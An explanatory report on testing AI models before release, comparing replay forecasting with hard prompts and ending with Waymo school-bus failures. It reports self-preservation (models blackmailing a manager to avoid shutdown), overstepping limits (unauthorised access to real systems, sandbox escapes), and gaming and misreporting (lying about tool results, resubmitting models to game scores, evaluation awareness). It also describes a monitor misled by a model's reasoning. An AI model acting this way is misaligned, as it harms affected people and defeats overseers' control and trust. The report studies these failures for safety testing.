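Counting the ties is reasonable because a perfect score might reassure a developer. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the real rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies, while the score on the extremism prompts in the newer, harder set stayed perfect. The earlier rise, from 0.1 to 2.0 with GPT-5.1, is proportionally larger but much less certain, because a rate of 2.0 in about 200,000 conversations amounts to roughly four flagged replies.

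For violent wrongdoing, the share of unsafe answers to the hard prompts rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but the rate in real use fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000. A model can get worse on the recorded conversations while improving on the far more numerous requests that don't resemble them. Both methods predicted that sexual content would decrease with GPT-5.2, but the real rate rose by two thirds.

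Replay had no advantage in the other 14 instances, where rates barely changed. It was right eight times and the hard prompts nine times, about what chance would give.

### Forecasting the rates themselves

For GPT-5.4 the researchers also compared forecasts of the actual rates. The hard prompts don't produce a rate directly, so Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category:

log q = α · log x + β

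Here x is the share of unsafe answers on the hard prompts and q is the rate in real use. The estimates of α and β came from only three earlier models, so the conversion from x to q was unreliable. The hard prompts are at a disadvantage here because OpenAI built them to show progress on difficult cases, not to estimate rates.

The table gives some of the results per 100,000 replies. The last column is a deliberately simple forecast that the new model will misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 did.

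| Misbehaviour | Measured in use | Replay | Hard prompts | Unchanged rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 56.0 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 17.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 11.4 | 12.0 | 0.7 | 13.3 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | – | 65.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | – | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | – | 11.0 |

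Replay gave the better estimate in six of the nine categories that the hard prompts cover. The most informative of these is non-violent wrongdoing, such as help with fraud. GPT-5.2 had given unsafe answers to 7.7 percent of the hard prompts in this category, and GPT-5.4 gave none. From this result, the fitted line predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4. The real rate was about 16 times higher and only about a seventh lower than GPT-5.2's.

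The six-out-of-nine result is less firm than it might seem. The team filed its first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release, then improved the replay software and filed new ones on 20 April 2026, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. At that stage replay led in eight of the nine categories. The researchers then found a mistake in their hard-prompt estimates, and correcting it reduced that to six. They say the corrected comparison should not count as confirmation of their hypothesis.

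### What went against replay

Replay did not beat a forecast that nothing would change. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score across all 20 was slightly worse on the measure the team had chosen in advance. The no-change forecast was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories.

Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay was closer than the simple forecast in eight of these, but in only three of the other nine. Nobody knows before a release which categories will change, and selecting those that did guarantees that the simple forecast is off by a factor of at least 1.5. The figure of eight out of 11 therefore overstates replay's advantage. A fairer argument for replay is a case such as lying about tools, in which the model misstates or invents what a tool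 returned. The rate more than tripled, and replay's forecast was within five percent of the new rate.

Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had done a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The forecast implied that the problem would almost disappear after release, but its rate tripled.

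To find the cause, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations. A perfect simulation should have matched the real rate, but large errors remained. Most of the error came from differences between the test software and the live product, and only a small part came from changes in what people asked. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This estimate is encouraging but untested, because they had not yet built such a copy.

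Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence for the third step, the search for unknown misbehaviour. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the audit would have found it in a replay before that release. However, the researchers established this afterwards, and calculator hacking is a single, fairly common fault, so it is weak evidence of how well the audit would find rarer ones.

All of this evidence comes from one company testing its own method on its own private data. The same GPT-5 graders produced both the forecasts and the rates that the team checked them against, so the comparison cannot reveal what the graders consistently miss.

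### The two methods on a later model

Since then, OpenAI has used replay alongside the hard prompts, and the two gave different results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model did very slightly better than GPT-5.5 on the hard prompts about sexual content, but replay forecast a 40 percent rise in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of replies. For gore, the new model did clearly worse on the hard prompts, but replay showed no significant change. OpenAI used a lenient significance test on many categories at once, so the forecast rise could be due to chance. OpenAI judged that the rise did not materially change the model's overall risk.

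Rates from real use could show which method was right if the measuring software stays the same. OpenAI could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the replay software too much since making them. A developer who wants to learn from its forecasts needs to keep a working copy of the old software.

The forecasts for use by OpenAI's own staff have been tested better. Replaying internal coding sessions suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring real sessions inside the company showed increases of similar size. During replays, OpenAI has another model imitate the tools so that the candidate can't delete anything real.

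### Whether models can tell that they are being tested

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues measured it by showing GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asking whether each was a test. It labelled as tests 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of replayed ones and between 98.9 and 100 percent of conventional evaluations. These evaluations included coding problems, competition mathematics and staged temptations to cheat, and GPT-5.2 seems to have recognised most of them from obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

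A model that can spot a test when asked may still work without considering whether it is being tested. The team therefore also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for remarks that it was undergoing an alignment test. Such remarks appeared in 26.8 percent of runs on tests for scheming, 0.018 percent of real conversations and 0.007 percent of replayed conversations.

These large differences don't show that replay has this advantage over the hard prompts, which also come from real conversations and were not among the conventional evaluations in the comparison. OpenAI notes that tests drawn from live traffic generally avoid the problem of models recognising them as tests. The hard prompts probably forecast poorly more because of which conversations OpenAI selected than because models recognised the prompts as tests.

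### The test with public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, shared with participants' consent. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates in 19 categories with those in live use.

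The forecasts were rough but informative. Their correlation with the real rates was 0.65, and 95 percent were within a factor of about 11 of those rates. GPT-5.1's calculator hacking reappeared at a rate similar to its rate in live use, even though the conversations predated the fault by more than a year. Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories connected with tools and longer tasks than in the other categories. WildChat contains few such tasks, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

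One finding by Sheahan and Carroll supports the use of deliberately difficult tests. They ranked models from several companies by how often a judge found fault with their replies to WildChat prompts, then compared this ranking with results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two rankings had 11 models in common and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs. Difficult artificial tests and everyday chat may both reflect a model's general quality, although Sheahan and Carroll are unsure whether this extends to the rare, serious failures that Petri is meant to find. The agreement also concerns whole models, whereas the hard prompts gave wrong forecasts for individual categories from one version to the next.

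### Why rare failures still need hard prompts

If a model gives usable instructions for a weapon once in 100,000 turns on average, a developer would have to replay about 300,000 ordinary turns to have a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once.

By the rule of three, a developer needs about 300,000 turns to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 100,000 turns. One sighting is not enough to tell whether a new model is worse than the old one. In 300,000 turns, a model with this failure rate will fail three times on average, and one with twice the rate will fail six times. But an unchanged model still has about an 8 percent chance of failing six or more times. Grader errors add noise, because if the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, the developer has to find about three real failures among 30 false alarms.

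The same search needs few prompts if they are hard. If the model fails on 2 percent of difficult requests about weapons, a developer who tests 150 of them has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. The developer can't infer from this how often the failure happens in use, but for a sufficiently dangerous failure, knowing that it can happen may be enough.

OpenAI says that its replays could not be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. At the same rate per message, it would happen a hundred times a day on a service that answers a billion messages daily. OpenAI therefore treats replay as a supplement to hard prompts and deliberate attacks by testers.

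Williams and colleagues suggest a way to combine the approaches, which they have not yet tried. A developer would replay extra conversations of a risky kind, then adjust the measured failure rate for the oversampling. For example, if all weapon failures fall within the 1 percent of traffic that concerns weapons, and the failure rate there is one in 1,000, then 3,000 randomly chosen turns from that traffic give a 95 percent chance of including at least one failure. Multiplying the rate by 0.01 gives the rate for all traffic. This works only if the developer knows which kinds of conversation contain the failures. The extra sample would miss requests that look harmless, and old conversations may give a new model no chance to misuse an ability that its predecessors lacked.

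## Anthropic's blackmail test and what a perfect score shows

Anthropic's best-known hard case is fictional, unlike OpenAI's hard prompts, which come from real conversations. In 2025 the company gave language models access to an invented firm's email and an opportunity to blackmail the person about to shut them down. Older Claude models often resorted to blackmail, and Anthropic reports that its newer ones never do. It has also published experiments on whether the training that improved the score changed the models' behaviour in situations unlike the test.

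### The scenario

The original study, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), covered 16 leading models from several developers. Each model was assigned a harmless business goal at a hypothetical company, where it could read sensitive information and send emails without anyone's approval. Anthropic then gave the model a reason to turn against the company, either a threat to replace it or a change in the company's direction that conflicted with the model's goal.

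In the blackmail scenario, the model learns that a manager is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4 drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless he called off the shutdown, although nobody had told it to do anything malicious. According to the study's highlights in beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment*, models from every developer behaved harmfully in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goal. Fortune (2025) reported that in a more extreme scenario, most of the models took actions that led to an executive's death.

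Anthropic made up the company, the emails and the affair for the test, and no real person received a threat. The scenario still counts as a hard case because earlier models handled it wrongly, but unlike the German invoice, it did not come from actual use. Nobody knows how often a deployed model will face such a situation. Anthropic also removed the easier alternatives to blackmail, so the blackmail rate measures what a model does when it has few other options.

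Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that this rate reached 96 percent for Opus 4 and that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly, meaning that it never resorts to blackmail.

### Training on the test and training on something else

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives the fuller technical account. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chat, with no examples of a model using tools. The researchers concluded that, without such examples, the model responded to the blackmail scenario by falling back on what it had learned from general text, which includes a lot of science fiction about AIs that misbehave. As evidence, they note that Claude Sonnet 4 did worse on a related test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

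Anthropic first tried training on material that resembled the test. It had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI with a strong goal could reach it by unethical means, for example by sabotaging a rival system. It then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted. This reduced Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent across three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

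Next they improved the answers by giving the model extra instructions about honesty and respect for rules while it generated the transcripts. They deleted those instructions before training. The new answers explained why the AI refused, and training on them lowered the rate to 3 percent.

For the third approach, they wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice. The AI has no goal of its own to protect and takes no action. This "difficult advice" set did as well on the three tests as a test-like set 28 times its size. (A token, the unit of size in the table, is a word or part of a word.)

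| Extra training for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| Test-like scenarios, with reasons, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The researchers also ran a broader automated assessment of many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on the test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour there, and the model trained on advice had the best overall result. The first finding is more worrying for a developer with a release gate, because training on copies of a hard case can remove the failure from the test and leave it elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the developer then loses a way of detecting the problem.

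Anthropic's released models fit this pattern. Sonnet 4.5 trained on the test-like scenarios and reached a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the 4.6 models, none of which trained on those scenarios. This is weaker evidence than the experiments on Sonnet 4, because the other models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in many other ways.

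The advice set was unlike the test, but Claude had also rewritten each of its answers to fit the constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent, hardly better than with no extra training. Training on material unlike the test was therefore not enough by itself. Separating the effect of the subject from the effect of the rewriting would require rewriting the test-like answers in the same way and comparing the two models on the broader assessment.

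Other training material that didn't resemble the test also helped. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well cut one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although neither dealt with the blackmail scenario. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, the benefit of such documents persisted through a later round of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and also appeared on a light version of the broader assessment. Adding descriptions of tools to ordinary chat exercises produced a small improvement on the blackmail-type tests, though the model never needed the tools.

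The researchers used the blackmail-type tests to compare many versions of their training sets. The tests therefore influenced the result even when no training example resembled them, so the broader assessment is better evidence of a general change. However, Anthropic carried out that assessment itself, and most of the experiments used its small and medium-sized models.

### Publicity and recognising the test

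A later model might score well because it was trained on descriptions of the scenario. Anthropic meant the exercise to attract attention. According to Willison (2026), a member of its alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the results had to be "visceral enough to land with people". The training data of newer models probably includes articles about the blackmailing AI.

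Publicity about the blackmail study cannot explain the experimental results, because Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 finished their general training on text before Anthropic published the study. It could have affected the perfect scores of later models, whose training text may have included descriptions of the scenario. Those models did not train on similar scenarios, but Haiku 4.5 was one of the two released models that did. Every perfect score therefore has at least one possible explanation other than a general improvement in the model's behaviour.

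It's hard to tell whether publicity about the test would raise or lower a model's score. A model that has read about the test might recognise it and refrain from blackmail. It might also pick up the idea that AIs in this position resort to blackmail, as Kutasov and colleagues think earlier models did from science fiction.

A similar problem arises if a model recognises the scenario as a test without having read about it. OpenAI found that one of its models could identify nearly all conventional tests when asked, and an affair that comes to light just before a shutdown seems fairly contrived. Kutasov and colleagues publish some of the reasoning from a model trained on the advice set. The model considers five options, including blackmail, and accepts the shutdown without remarking that the situation might be staged. This is mildly reassuring, but it is a single example, and a model does not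 always write down what affects its answer.

Recognition could also make the score worse. Kutasov and colleagues think the old models treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it. If so, a more believable scenario might have produced less blackmail. A developer could test this by varying the scenario's realism and checking whether the blackmail rate changes.

In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies of new scenarios in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified the labels used to monitor other AIs and coached whistleblowers. Anthropic presents these as a follow-up to the blackmail study and notes substantial progress on the original test. The new failures came from a broad search through simulated workplaces, and a fixed scenario cannot replace that search.

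### What happened in the 2026 cybersecurity tests

In the four 2026 incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed the fourth. A later search of 481 million found no others of similar severity.

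The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. Anthropic's May 2026 claim of perfect scores on its blackmail test covers the released Opus 4.6, though not necessarily the early version in the incident, and appears to cover Opus 4.7. Mythos 5 came out in June, and the research model was for internal use, so the claim does not show whether either had passed.

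If Opus 4.7 had indeed passed the blackmail test, passing did not rule out this failure. The score can still be accurate, because the blackmail scenario tests whether a model will harm someone to save itself or its goal. In the incidents, the models were trying to finish the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond it. The company identified two problems, recklessness and biased reasoning. A reckless model is willing to cause harm to complete a task, and a model with biased reasoning interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

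Mythos 5 was the most serious case. It repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same evidence one piece at a time, the copies judged 79 percent of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged that the systems were real for only about 1 percent of its actions. Anthropic then replayed parts of the transcript with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model became more likely to admit possible harm but went on much as before. It abandoned its original plan only when told explicitly that the target was on the public internet.

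Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice that access was forbidden greatly reduced its attempts. Two models can fail the same kind of case for different reasons, so a fix for one may not work for the other.

The length of the runs also mattered. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time three turns later. A short test that ended with the reminder would have made the model look fairly obedient, but the actual runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

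Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release testing did not warn it of misbehaviour this severe. It had seen milder forms of both problems in earlier models, but it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real.

### Turning the incidents into tests

Anthropic has since built three scenarios from incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere and made them a standard part of testing before release. The first is an exercise that a model can solve only by going outside its permitted scope. The second consists of coding tasks that the model cannot finish without testing or breaking the limits of its sandbox. The third is a simplified version of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. All three run in simulation. The table shows how often six of the models misbehaved.

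| Model | Severe harm in the impossible exercise | Attempted sandbox escape | Simulated Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic credits Sonnet 4.6 with a perfect blackmail score, yet the model tried to leave its sandbox in 70 percent of runs. Results also vary across the new tests. Mythos 5.1 never tried to escape but caused severe harm in a third of its runs on the impossible exercise. A gate that used only the Hugging Face scenario would have passed every model in the table, including Mythos 5. That scenario can detect at least some bad models, because a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs.

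An automated auditor was trying to provoke the models, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise outside a test, so the percentages don't estimate behaviour in ordinary use. In every run of the impossible exercise that ended in severe harm, the model had also correctly described some part of the situation as fake. Recognising the simulation seems to have made behaviour worse here, whereas people usually worry that models will behave better when they notice a test.

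Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 also did better than Mythos 5 on a separate test of biased reasoning. Anthropic had not been tracking the problem closely when it trained the two newer models, so the improvement probably came from changes it had made for other reasons. That is more encouraging than an improvement on a test the developers were working towards. Anthropic did not find a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour.

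The incidents also exposed a weakness in using models as graders. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. Developers who use a model to grade hard cases should check whether its verdicts change when it sees only the tested model's actions.

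Anthropic did nearly all of this analysis itself. It has hired METR, which evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts and staff.

### Automated researchers and ten known failures

Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly on one family of failures. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried to fix ten, including sycophancy, deception and invented facts, and left most of the work to Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, five copies of Claude read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the search could last up to 48 hours.

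Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. For each one, the researchers calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had covered:

closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.60 to 0.80 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n results and takes the nth root. If a method closes 80 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 5 percent on another, the ordinary average is 42.5 percent, but the geometric mean is √(0.80 × 0.05), or 20 percent. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall, however well it does on the rest.

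The automated researchers never saw the test questions. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also held back another benchmark with the same kind of problem in a different setting. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed 26 to 96 percent of the gap on the benchmarks used in the search. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Trained models also scored better than untrained ones in audits with Anthropic's Petri tool for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

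This is better evidence of transfer than a pass on the original benchmarks, although the held-out tests covered the same kind of failure. Chen and colleagues deliberately chose tests of the same kind, because a method that stops a model from lying under pressure might not stop it from lying when instructed to.

The most useful result for anyone building a hard-case set comes from a smaller experiment, in which the researchers repeated the search for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model is processing, but used only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. Of two benchmarks it had not seen, it closed 2.0 percent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 11.9 percent. A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a similar result. Three teams each worked on a single benchmark, and none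 of their winning methods produced an average improvement of any size on the others.

Some jailbreak defenses did well by making the model refuse more requests of every kind. The researchers rejected these using a separate test of harmless requests, on which one model's compliance fell to 6 percent. The fuel bill in the invoice example, where the point really is a decimal point, serves the same purpose.

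A method failed another check, on general ability, only if its score on a test of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions was so far below the untrained model's that their margins of error did not overlap. Because the tests had only 200 to 300 questions each, a drop of up to about 11 points could pass. Scores for following instructions fell with all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Chen and colleagues accept that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that ability is unchanged.

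They also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the automated researcher resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. A release gate has the same problem if a team can re-run it until it passes. None of the methods they report came from cheating.

The automated researchers outscored 28 human specialists, but the comparison is uneven. The specialists had up to eight hours to write down an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the best automated method was one of roughly 150 attempts.

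In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8. It closed 65 percent of the gap with about 2,400 training examples, compared with 72 percent for the released model. The score came from the same kind of Petri audit that had guided the search, so it does not measure how the model would do on other kinds of tests.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks and audits only approximate behaviour in use, and that they did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive later training on other tasks. The method also requires a failure that somebody already knows how to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how, without a reliable measure, automated research might look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor models notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a system is safe.

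Chen and colleagues propose three lines of research on new or rare failures. The first is to turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test that models find hard to recognise as a test. The second is to estimate the probability of very rare failures accurately enough for automated researchers to work on reducing them. The third is to train a model to predict the next generation's failures from those of earlier generations. Developers could first try this on past generations, whose failures they already know.

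## Self-driving cars, fire engines and school buses

A language model's failure is fairly easy to store because most of it is text. To rerun a self-driving car's mistake, developers have to rebuild the street and everyone on it. They do this in simulation and keep the rebuilt scenes in scenario libraries, their industry's version of a hard-case set.

In 2025, cars operated by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children. Waymo found a cause and fixed it, but violations continued.

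### From an incident to a scenario

One of the first known incidents took place in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened its investigation with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). According to the notice, a Waymo car with no safety operator inside approached a school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and had extended its stop arm, a folding sign that tells other drivers to stop. The car stopped at first, but then drove around the front of the bus, near the children getting off, and away down the other side.

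To turn this mistake into a hard case, engineers would use the car's sensor recordings to reconstruct the road and the positions of the bus and the children at each moment. They would then put a simulated car on the side street a few seconds before the mistake and let the new software drive it.

The recording is only reliable while the new software drives as the old software did. If the new version brakes two seconds earlier, a recorded van behind it will follow its old path and hit the car, although a real driver would have braked. The developer therefore needs models of other road users that react to the car, and a mistake in those models can produce a false pass or a false failure.

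Next, the engineers vary the scene. With four directions of approach, five distances, five kinds of light and three delays before the stop arm folds in, one incident becomes 300 scenarios. The set also needs cases where the car doesn't have to stop, such as a parked bus with its lights off. Each run has to continue after the car stops, because the Atlanta car did stop, and a test that ended at that point would have passed it.

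The developer then runs every new release on the library and needs a standard for passing. In a method for testing collision avoidance published in 2022, Waymo compares its software with a model of a human driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger. Waymo collects conflicts that other road users start, such as a car pulling out in front, and simulates how the software and the model driver would each respond. The software should avoid collisions and serious injuries at least as well as the model driver.

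Waymo made a comparison of this kind after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. She had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports Waymo's claims that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that a fully attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. If the simulated driver also started at 17 mph, the comparison can't show whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly past a school at drop-off time. NHTSA is investigating the incident, including how the cars are meant to behave near schools at those hours.

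A collision standard is even less useful for the school bus cases. Waymo reports no collisions in those incidents, so a test based only on collisions would have counted every one as a success. The library needs a separate rule, for example that the car must stay stopped until the bus's lights are off and its stop arm is in.

### The August release

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, describes the fault fairly clearly. The software already had a feature that kept the car from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version that predicted other road users' intentions in a new way. This version sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

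If this account is right, the August release caused negative flips even though nobody had changed the feature that misfired. A scenario library is well suited to catching such mistakes, because the situation was familiar and the correct behaviour is written into traffic law. Waymo does not state in the recall report whether the release had passed any school-bus scenarios. It may have passed some, because the fault appeared only in certain circumstances.

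The violations may have begun before the August release. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations by Waymo cars since May 2025. The release cannot have caused any that happened before it.

### The repair and what followed

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and on 30 October an internal committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November, Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked whether the company had a suitable fix and would file a recall for it. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall eight days later. The cars needed no further work because they already had the new software.

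Waymo says the repair went out after a "successful validation", but does not say which scenarios it ran or what counted as success. NHTSA requested this information in a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which covers every relevant test and simulation and the criteria Waymo used to judge them.

In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated 20 November, lawyers for the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Five happened after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the updates, because Waymo did not finish installing them until 17 November. The district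 asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road at the start and end of the school day. Waymo refused, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

The later violations are harder to explain away. By late January the Austin total had risen to 23. The four new violations came in roughly six school weeks, excluding holidays, when the district's earlier rate of about 1.5 a week would have produced about nine. If the rate had not changed, there would have been about a 5 percent chance of seeing four or fewer, so Waymo's claim of a material improvement is plausible, but the repair had not ended the problem.

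One of those January cases had a different cause from the one Waymo had repaired. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes how a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus on the morning of 12 January. The car then sent a human remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

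A scenario that tested only the software could easily have missed this failure. The car stopped, flagged its uncertainty and requested help, so it would have passed a simulation in which engineers always supplied the right answer. The test needs to cover the whole arrangement, including the wording of the question and what the car does when the answer conflicts with its camera data. Waymo did look for more varied data. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that it met the school district in December to review data collection on different light patterns and conditions.

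### Where the matter stands

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether a repair was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the filing, in which NHTSA cites "a large number of reported incidents" and says that a majority happened after 17 November 2025, when every car had the repair. NHTSA has not found that the repair was inadequate, and it has not published the total number of incidents.

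A "majority" of incidents after the repair is less damning than it sounds. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine school weeks before the repair was complete, and about 36 more school weeks passed before the new query. If NHTSA counted incidents up to the query and the rate never changed, about 80 percent of them would fall after the repair. If the true share is just over half, the rate fell by roughly three quarters. This calculation ignores any growth in Waymo's service, and without the incident counts, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell which share is closer to the truth.

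Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and reports it. Waymo's first known case did not lead to a citation. Its recall report counted 12 citations up to mid-November 2025, shortly before Austin alone reported 19 violations.

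The most useful missing figure is the number of times the cars have encountered a stopped school bus, which NHTSA asked for in its December letter. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. At 3,000 a week, ten weeks without a violation would put the failure rate below about one in 10,000 by the rule of three, which applies here because the encounters come from actual driving.

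### The fire engine and the school bus

Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, that developers should stop relying on repairs to one observed failure at a time. Their main example begins with a fatal crash in 2023, when a car driving itself hit a parked fire engine that had its lights on. By their account, the same system failed in 2025 at a parked school bus that also had its lights on. They see the same underlying problem in both cases, which is that the system did not stop for a public service vehicle standing in traffic with people nearby. They argue that repairing that whole class of failures after the first crash would have prevented the second failure.

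The example is weaker than the argument it is meant to support. Chang and colleagues cite no record that the developer repaired the fire-engine failure. They infer the repair from the absence of later reports of such crashes. If the developer made no repair, the second failure is not evidence about whether repairs generalise. The news stories they cite also concern different products, which Tesla sells separately. The 2023 story is about a Tesla on Autopilot, and the 2025 story is about a Tesla on FSD that knocked down child-sized dummies.

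Waymo's repair and the later violations are both on record. The violations involved the same kind of vehicle as the repair, so they raise doubts about how well a repair covers even its own narrow class.

### Why the last failures take so long

Chang and colleagues support their argument with a simple mathematical model. A newly released system has M scenarios in which it would fail. In each round, one of the M scenarios occurs at random on the road. If the developer has not yet fixed that scenario, the system fails and the developer tries to fix it, succeeding with probability p_R.

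Suppose s scenarios are still unrepaired. The chance that a round turns up one of them and that the repair works is (s/M) · p_R, so the average wait for the next successful repair is M/(s · p_R) rounds. Adding up these waits from s = M down to s = 1 gives

expected rounds, one scenario at a time = (M/p_R) · H_M

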